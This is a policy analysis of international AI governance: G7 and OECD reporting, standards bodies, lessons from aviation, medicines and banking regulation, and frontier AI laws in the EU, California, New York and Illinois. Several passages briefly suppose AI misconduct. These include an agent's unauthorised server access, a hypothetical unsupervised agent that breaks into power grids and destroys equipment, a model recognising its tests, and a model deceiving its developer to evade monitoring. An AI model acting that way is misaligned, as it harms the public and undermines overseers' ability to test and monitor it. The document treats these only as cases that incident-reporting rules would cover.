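The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has come closest to a common reporting format for AI developers. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions, such as testing advanced systems before release and reporting on their limitations. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 so that companies could explain how they followed the code. Its seven parts cover:

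- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on AI systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- investing in research on safety
- advancing human and global interests

Twenty organisations had responded when the OECD published the first reports in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. This was a respectable start for a voluntary exercise, but the group included both developers of frontier models and companies whose work carries much smaller risks.

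The reports have a common structure, so a reader can easily find what two companies say about the same subject. Comparing the substance is much harder because the questions are mostly open-ended, companies answer in prose, and the OECD does not audit the answers. If two developers say they test for cyber risks, one may have given its model fifty attempts with specialist tools and the other a single attempt with none. The framework does not require developers to run a common test or report scores in a common unit.

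The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the new version uses additional sources of data. They also described efforts to get more organisations to use the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents. This could make one part of the reports more comparable. If one company classifies an agent's unauthorised access to a server as a security breach and another calls it a testing error, their incident totals are not comparable. But a common classification would not make tests before release more comparable.

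G7 leaders left the framework out of the texts they adopted at Évian a month later, even though they discussed incident sharing. The omission may just reflect a crowded agenda, but it weakens the incentive to report. A company that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty, and the leaders made no new promise of easier access to their markets in return for a good report. The companies' participation shows that they will accept a common set of headings, but not that they would accept common tests whose results could embarrass them.

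### Did the standards draw on the assessments?

There is no clear evidence that any of these standards began with an international scientific assessment. SC 42 dates from 2017, the Commission requested the European standards in May 2023, and the G7 adopted the Hiroshima code that October, all before Bengio's team published even its interim report in May 2024. EN 18286 follows a requirement in the AI Act, and Appia builds on ISO/IEC standards and other existing frameworks. The institutes' methods come largely from their own tests and their work with developers.

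An assessment could still influence later versions, because the UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and takes part in the joint tests.

There is some evidence that the International AI Safety Report directly influenced laws. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on it and on a report the state commissioned. Participants also said that the international report's categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appear in Chinese AI law. They spoke anonymously, and the summary does not trace particular legal wording to the report. If they are right, assessments may give legislators a shared vocabulary without going through a standards committee, but two countries can use the same categories and still set different tests for the risks in each.

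### Do companies dominate the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the public to have access to the minutes of committee meetings, and consultants to be required to disclose their clients. The group argued that European standards can have legal effects, so the public should know who writes them.

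The Commission replied that it considered companies' central role reasonable, because the work needs highly technical experts with industry experience and companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it appears. Its results are on a platform the public cannot use, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert might work as a consultant for a large developer. A headcount also does not measure how much time each person can spend on drafting, and a company can more easily pay an engineer to attend every meeting than a charity can.

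Still, the Commission gave some evidence that companies do not control everything. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that hosts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and consumer experts take part in all the working groups. The EU helps pay for this participation through grants of about €4 million a year to the four officially recognised interest groups, for work on all standards, not only those on AI. Those groups still report that the cost and length of the process make it hard to contribute.

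The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she wanted the process to be more open, her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The argument from expertise is strongest for the technical parts of a standard. A developer's engineers may be the first to notice that a new tool makes a cyber test too easy, or that a model has learned to recognise it. The argument is much weaker for thresholds, because knowing how a model works does not entitle an engineer to decide how much danger other people should accept. Companies also no longer hold all the relevant expertise. Government institutes now employ people who test frontier models and could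 check a company's claims about what is technically possible.

Appia gives companies a larger role than JTC 21 does, since its members write the specifications and outsiders only advise. Some members could earn money by testing products against criteria they helped write. These arrangements are tolerable for a voluntary specification that competes with others. If a government wrote an Appia specification into law, it would need to review the text much as the Commission reviews European standards. It could also require the authors to disclose their employers and clients, which would not reduce the working groups' expertise.

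## How aviation, medicines and banking aligned national rules

The European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that governments may refuse to base their laws on a common standard. In aviation, medicines and banking, many governments have adopted largely the same rules while keeping their own inspectors, courts and penalties. None of these sectors has a global regulator, and the consequences for a country that ignores the common rules differ considerably between them.

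### Aviation: countries check one another

Towards the end of the Second World War, governments expected international air travel to grow quickly. Airlines would need to fly into countries that had not inspected their aircraft or licensed their pilots. Delegates from 52 countries negotiated the Chicago Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in December 1944 and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO now has 193 member states.

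ICAO's standards cover subjects such as pilot licences, flight recorders and the transport of lithium batteries. Technical panels of industry experts do most of the drafting. Governments may recommend these experts, but the experts are not supposed to represent those governments. ICAO's Council, which has members from 36 countries, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The other countries then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of them do.

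A country that does not want to follow a standard can file a "difference", which tells the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) how its own rules will deviate. ICAO can therefore adopt a standard without waiting for the most reluctant government. However, other countries may respond to a difference by refusing approval to that country's airlines. In the case studies that Microsoft published in 2024, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz write that this risk gives governments a practical reason to comply eventually.

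ICAO also audits its members' laws and aviation authorities, but not individual airlines, and publishes the results. It cannot punish a country that does badly, but other governments can restrict that country's airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency Amodei wants to copy for AI, runs its own assessments of whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA also sent experts to help, and restored Mexico's rating in September 2023.

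The penalty applied to every Mexican airline, including any with an excellent safety record. That seems unfair to careful airlines, but it gives them a reason to press their government for better inspectors.

These checks came long after governments had agreed on the standards. The FAA began its assessments in 1992, and ICAO made its audits compulsory only in 1999, more than half a century after the Chicago conference.

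ICAO has had less success where its members want different things. The European Union lost patience with ICAO's slow progress on carbon emissions and drew up its own scheme, which would cover foreign airlines. China and Russia stayed out of the voluntary phase of ICAO's later scheme, arguing that its targets were unfair to developing countries. The United States has imposed its own security screening rules on foreign airlines since the September 2001 attacks.

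### The Boeing 737 MAX

Few countries have the resources to repeat the full safety assessment of every aircraft their airlines buy, so they rely heavily on the regulator in the country where it is made. The United States and the EU have a formal agreement to accept many of each other's findings. When the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, regulators elsewhere accepted most of its work.

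The FAA had itself delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor, and had made the software more powerful during development. Key FAA staff did not fully understand the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

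China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The EU's regulator followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. ICAO could not have grounded it, because that decision is up to individual countries. The EU's regulator carried out its own review of the redesigned aircraft and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

Mutual recognition allowed one authority's mistake to spread to dozens of countries. Something similar could happen with AI if a Japanese regulator accepted a British institute's report on a model, and the institute had relied on the developer's figures for the tests it could not run. Japan could protect itself by repeating a sample of the tests and keeping the right to suspend the model. Abandoning mutual recognition would be a poor solution because most countries have too few specialists to do the whole assessment themselves.

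### Medicines: one dossier, separate decisions

Around 1960 the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Many governments responded by requiring companies to prove that new medicines were safe and effective, but they wrote their requirements separately. By the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat expensive tests, including animal tests, to satisfy slightly different rules.

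In April 1990 the regulators of those three markets and their pharmaceutical trade associations founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Industry held three of the six founding seats. Regulators and company scientists draft each guideline together. Each region then holds a public consultation on the draft, and the regulators alone decide whether to adopt it. Each member puts the guideline into effect in its own way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, issues it as guidance, which companies can depart from if they have a good reason.

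Harmonisation often meant compromise. For long-term drug toxicity tests on dogs and other non-rodents, American regulators had wanted twelve months and European ones accepted six. The ICH settled on nine in 1998, but the EU continued to accept six-month studies.

The ICH's best-known product is the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for the application a company submits to sell a medicine. It has five modules:

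- administrative documents, which remain specific to each region
- summaries of the evidence
- the medicine's ingredients and manufacture
- laboratory and animal studies
- studies in people

Members agreed on the layout in 2000, ten years after the ICH began, and the EU and Japan made it compulsory in 2003. A company can now prepare most of an application once for all these authorities. This is a fairly pure form of regulatory interoperability, because each authority reads the same evidence but makes its own decision.

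The decisions can still differ sharply. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, under a procedure that accepts indirect evidence of benefit. That December the EU's expert committee recommended against it, and Japanese experts asked for more data. Such disagreements may frustrate companies and patients, but they also protect people. If one authority had decided for all three markets, a mistake would have affected patients in all of them.

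Countries face no penalty for ignoring ICH guidelines. Regulators adopt them mainly because companies then bring new medicines to their market sooner and with less duplicated work. The ICH has admitted many more members since its founding, including China's regulator in 2017, and applicants must implement certain basic guidelines before they can join. But countries outside the three founding markets had little say in the early guidelines, and local manufacturers with small budgets can find them expensive to follow.

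### Banking: a common ratio and uneven adoption

The German bank Herstatt failed in June 1974, leaving foreign banks without payments they were owed. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, had set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee has no founding treaty and no legal power. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to Microsoft's case study by Christina Parajon Skinner. They promise to apply the committee's standards to their internationally active banks.

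It took the committee 14 years to agree on a common rule for bank capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses. American banks complained that Japanese competitors could lend more cheaply because their government let them hold less capital. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common measure between themselves, and the prospect of those two financial centres applying it to foreign banks helped to bring in Japan and the rest. The 1988 accord required

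capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

The weights reflect how risky each type of loan is. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies, with a weight of 100%, and $100 million to homebuyers, with a weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 million, so it needs at least $12 million of capital.

Large banks argued that these weights were crude, and a second accord in 2004 let them use their own models to estimate risk. The financial crisis of 2008 showed that many had far too little capital. In 2013 the committee gave banks the same hypothetical loans to assess and found that differences between their models could raise or lower a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from 10%. Because banks controlled the measurement, the figures they reported under a uniform rule were not comparable.

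The committee adopted a third accord in 2010 and completed it in 2017. Since 2012 it has reviewed how members apply the accord and published grades. In 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant" but imposed no penalty. American regulators proposed their version of the final parts in 2023, banks campaigned hard against it, and the Federal Reserve announced a much milder plan the next year. Britain and the EU then postponed some of their own rules, partly so that their banks would not face stricter requirements than American ones. Concern about competition had also led members to adopt the first accord.

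Skinner also points out that outsiders cannot easily learn who sits on the working groups, which makes the groups easier for special interests to capture. National legislatures do not control the committee, though its standards often end up in national law.

### Listing countries that do not comply

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) combats money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 because drug traffickers could move their profits to whichever country had the weakest checks. Like the Basel Committee, it has no legal power, but it puts much stronger pressure on countries that fall short.

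FATF members evaluate one another. They check whether a country has the right laws, then visit to judge how well those laws work against 11 outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere treat business with a listed country as riskier, so its companies may face extra checks and slower payments. FATF has about 40 members, but around 200 economies have committed to its recommendations.

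The listing works because private banks do most of the enforcing to protect themselves. But along with criminals, banks may cut off charities and migrant workers sending money home. Skinner notes that FATF has had more trouble than Basel in getting countries to comply, because money laundering happens in many places whose governments lack the staff or the will to fight it. Estimates of the money laundered each year still range from 2% to 5% of the world's economic output.

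### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and anti-money-laundering (FATF). It would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, and leave national regulators to deal with companies. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

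A country would need adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The paper describes a system in which developers need a licence to train or release any model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 operations. AI companies and large data centres would need licences too. Countries with small governments could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but would still have to impose the penalties themselves.

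Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. If a country's regulator let a developer release a model that can break into a power company's network, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate. The country's carmakers might then lose export markets if they had used local AI to design their cars. Like Mexico's airlines, they would have a strong reason to demand a better regulator.

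Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a trading partner and hope that another government will do it. If each country had to write the ban into its law, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. The drawback is that an important country could leave and cause others to follow.

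The design also keeps commercial secrets within each country, because American inspectors would examine American developers. A single international inspectorate would have to see the most advanced methods in every country, and some governments might join mainly to copy them. The organisation would still need to know a lot about frontier models to write useful standards.

The proposal has two serious weaknesses. The first is that border controls would not work well for AI. A customs officer can see which country an aircraft comes from but not whether an engineer used a particular AI model to design a gearbox, and cannot stop somebody from downloading an open model. The second is that few governments have enough leverage. The FAA could downgrade Mexico because Mexico needs the American market far more than the United States needs Mexican airlines, but most frontier developers are in the United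 States and China, and few governments could realistically exclude either country. Certification would therefore put the most pressure on countries that matter least to frontier safety.

Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have since held several summits but have not created the organisation.

### The Council of Europe's convention

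Governments have made more progress with a treaty that requires much less of them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Uruguay have also signed, but China has not.

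Signing the treaty does not bind a country to it. The treaty takes effect about three months after five parties, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from countries that are.

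The EU's ratification in May 2026 was fairly uncontroversial. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Complying was also easy for the EU because of how the treaty treats companies.

The convention's principles apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private companies, a government must address the risks but can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show three approaches:

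| Party | How it will deal with private companies |
|---|---|
| EU | Apply the principles through the AI Act and other EU laws |
| Norway | Apply the principles directly |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures |

A frontier developer could therefore face detailed legal duties in one country and much looser measures in another, even if both countries comply with the convention. The convention also sets no common test for models and no trade penalty for a country that ignores it. It could give courts and legislators a common vocabulary but would do little to make the rules on frontier models compatible.

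This looks like an example of the trade-off that *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) calls breadth versus depth. It is hard for a treaty to both attract many countries and make strict demands. The paper's example is the Paris Agreement, whose negotiators kept legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The AI convention's negotiators made a similar compromise, but it still has only one ratification.

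Companies have reason to be comfortable with such light duties. Microsoft has signed a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Four conditions helped governments align their rules in the older sectors, though no sector had all of them to the same degree.

| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Banking | Frontier AI |
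|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurements | Largely | Largely | Yes, but banks' own models weakened them | Few |
| Few producers | Yes, for large aircraft | Research-based companies in three main markets | A limited number of international banks | Yes, for new frontier models |
| A valuable market to exclude from | Yes | Yes | Yes | For most countries, but less so for China |
| Shared interest among rivals | Strong on safety | Strong | Strong after a crisis | Limited |

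Proposals for AI treaties disagree on which models to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. National laws also differ in structure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries only use outright bans, while others also allow some things under conditions. Only a handful of places ban a capability itself, rather than something a person does with AI. An agreement written as a list of bans would be awkward to put into law in a country that prefers conditional permits.

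Governments do not have to settle every definition first, however. They have adopted 13 conventions and protocols against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is, as Julia Morse notes in Microsoft's collection. The medicines regulators standardised the application dossier while still disagreeing about individual drugs. Regulators could likewise agree on a common dossier for frontier models well before they agree on a common passing score. Experience with the Basel banking rules suggests that they should not let developers calculate their own scores.

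Few companies develop frontier AI models, just as few make large aircraft, but a model is a file, so it is much easier to copy than an airliner. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Rules for a few large companies could therefore work well for the newest models but fail to cover models with the same capabilities a few years later.

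**Market access.** Access to the American or European market matters a great deal to most developers but less to Chinese ones, as with Altman's forum. Trager and colleagues' ban would put more pressure on China than a ban on AI products alone, because it would cover ordinary goods, which China exports in large quantities. It would also be much more likely to start a trade war. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, but Cihon and colleagues report that later environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization rules. Trager and colleagues think their restrictions could be compatible with trade law, but a government that lost its exports would surely challenge them.

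**Shared interest** is probably the hardest condition to meet. Every country with an airline benefits when foreign aircraft are safe, and even rival countries want their banks to be paid. But armies and intelligence services want some of the AI capabilities that a regulator might restrict. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of the UN Security Council's permanent members diverge more on AI than on aviation.

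Nuclear history offers some guidance on when rivals cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. One contrasts two attempts to control nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

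The United States and China may also share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, which might support a narrow agreement on securing models against theft. Another study that Hatz reviews found that even cooperation on nuclear safety needed a lot of trust when the technology was complex, because explaining a safeguard could reveal how the weapon worked. Detailed AI tests raise the same problem.

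Conditions are much better among allies, which already run joint tests and worry less about sharing secrets with one another. They could start with a common dossier and accept parts of each other's testing, while keeping the right to repeat a test or refuse a model. The Basel accord began with an even smaller group. Britain and the United States agreed on a capital ratio, and other countries found it costly to stay out. But Britain and the United States controlled the financial centres that foreign banks most needed, and a group of AI regulators without the United States would not have comparable power over American developers.

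## Laws on frontier developers in Europe, the United States and Asia

American developers already face binding rules at home, written by state legislatures rather than Congress. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. No treaty connects these laws, but a developer can use many of the same documents to comply with all four.

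### What the laws require

Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details these duties in a voluntary safety chapter. A developer that signs the chapter writes a safety framework. The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025).

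The state laws rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. All three states' laws address "catastrophic" risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

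| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; the developer publishes a summary where necessary | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
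| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same as New York |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Developer describes any it uses | Developer describes any it uses | Annual audit, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
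| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, apart from the duties that start in 2028 |

The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. The developer would take in enough revenue to cover the largest Californian fine in about ten minutes. The effect of the state laws probably depends more on a company's fear of bad publicity, or of lawsuits that cite its published promises, than on the fines.

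None of the three states can block a model's release on the ground that it is too dangerous. In California, a developer that finds its new model can break into a power company's network may still release it if the developer follows its own framework and does not mislead the public about the risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company that signed the European code has promised not to proceed if it judges the systemic risk unacceptable, but it largely sets its own criteria for that judgement. The European Commission has stronger powers if it disagrees. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

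New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming their main owners. They must also pay a share of the cost of supervision. Registration resembles licensing, but a developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

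### A blackout on 1 March 2027

Suppose an American developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its AI agents, acting without supervision, has broken into power companies in New York State and Germany and destroyed equipment. The damage exceeds $1 billion, and hospitals are running on generators. The developer is above every threshold and has signed the European code.

| Deadline | Who must receive a report | Rule |
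|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | An appropriate authority, such as the police | All three state laws |
| Wednesday 3 March | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | European code |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency | SB 315 |
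| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

In Europe, signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If the developer resolved this incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June.

One text could satisfy all these authorities. The states mainly ask for the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. California and New York also provide for the developer to say whether the incident involved internal use. The European report also covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective measures. The Commission issued a template for it in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The developer could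 fill in the template with what it knew by Tuesday morning, add a paragraph explaining why the incident met the states' definition, and send the result to all the authorities. All four laws would let it correct or extend the report later.

But it would still have to send that report to at least six offices, because none of these laws accepts a report to another state or to Brussels as a substitute. The three states provide for substitution only by equivalent federal rules. California may let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York may do the same, but would require a copy of each report at the same time. The "Interoperability" section in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would let a federal rule replace the whole Act if the rule also required independent audits.

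Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would also recognise foreign and out-of-state rules. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could satisfy the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by complying with another state's similar law. However, the bill's main purpose is to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Recognising the European code would be useful without that shield, and legislators could easily separate the two.

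Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes an EU plan for high-risk AI systems in sectors where companies already report incidents under other laws. Under the AI Act, these companies would report only violations of fundamental rights. The draft also aims to align reporting with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", but it doesn't cover general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

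Different definitions would cause more trouble than different deadlines. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the theft of a model's weights among the serious incidents that signatories must report, even if nobody is hurt. The three states require a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Conversely, a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring may be reportable in all three states before it does any damage, while the European definition concentrates on harm and security breaches. SB 53 once had a broader definition, but to meet opponents' concerns, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which probably widened the gap with Europe.

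### How the laws came to resemble one another

Lawyers disagree about how similar the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "common state-level regulatory model", whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". All three states define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words, but their reporting deadlines and audit rules differ.

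Much of the similarity between the state laws comes from copying. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The original text, which was quite different from SB 53, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version "saw much of the text replaced with the similar California law", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and, unlike California, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Illinois then borrowed from both states and added the audit.

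Legislators had a political reason to copy another state's AI law. Congress had failed in 2025 to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, and the White House was looking for other ways to stop them. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states might better withstand a federal challenge. Governor Newsom had also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

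The similarities with Europe have more to do with the people involved and existing company practice. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Markus Anderljung reviewed a draft, and Anka Reuel of Stanford helped write the report. All three also chaired or vice-chaired working groups on the European code. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's leaders, had joined Suleyman and Amodei in writing the 2023 proposal for an international panel.

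Frontier developers had already written the kind of document that both sets of rules require. In SB 53, California's legislature found that major companies had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some gave too little information. New York's legislature repeated that finding nearly word for word. Legislators in different places could easily agree to make an existing document compulsory. Agreeing on when a company must withhold a model would have been much harder, because the companies' own frameworks differ on this.

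### What companies lobbied for

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) describes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. He wants states to agree on three elements: incident reports, independent audits and a published safety framework with risk assessments. He warns them against adding much else, and thinks federal experts should handle technical reviews and national security.

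Lehane published the essay nine days after Illinois enacted SB 315, so it cannot be why the three laws match. But OpenAI had already argued for making laws compatible in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California law if the developer had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not recognise the European code. It accepted only the narrower principle that a federal incident-reporting rule might replace its own.

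Other companies and trade associations influenced the content of SB 53 more visibly. Anthropic supported the bill in September 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. By then the legislature had already dropped an audit requirement due to begin in 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's analysis attributes these changes to "opposition concerns" but does not identify which company or association was behind each one.

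### The part played by international assessments

The evidence of influence here is better for the International AI Safety Report than for any technical standard. The committee that examined SB 53 used the report's three categories of risk, its definition of artificial general intelligence and its account of the "evidence dilemma". Bommasani and colleagues also cited it in their own report. SB 53's findings include praise for that second report and a nearly exact copy of one of its principles, about giving companies incentives to protect consumers.

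SB 53 also refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", the first two of the three categories in the International AI Safety Report. The corresponding sentence in New York's RAISE Act derives from California's but mentions only "catastrophic risks", so a researcher who read only the RAISE Act would miss this trace of the report.

The report contributed arguments and vocabulary, but most of the operative rules came from elsewhere. The threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. The safety frameworks came from companies. Because SB 1047 came before the report's first full edition, California would probably have considered a frontier AI law anyway, though the report may have made SB 53 easier to defend.

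No common standard connected the assessment to the law. All three states require developers to explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A future standard for testing cyber capabilities could fall under this requirement without new legislation, but developers could still decide how closely to follow it. The AI Act's presumption of conformity gives companies a stronger incentive to follow a standard, but no European standard for frontier models exists yet.

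### Who signed the European code

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to Outlook Business, xAI considered the code's rules on transparency and copyright harmful. The list includes neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

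Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). His objection has some basis, since the Act states its duties in a few lines and the code adds many procedures. But the Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it assesses risks and reports incidents. California law requires it to publish a safety framework anyway.

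The signatories had practical reasons to accept the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. CSET goes further, saying that signing creates a presumption of conformity. This seems too strong, because the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the Act reserves the presumption for formal standards.

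Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended the code to companies as "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Critics of industry influence could quote those words against the code. The US government, by contrast, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies had some choice about signing, since Meta refused and xAI signed only one of the three chapters, but they had no choice about the underlying law.

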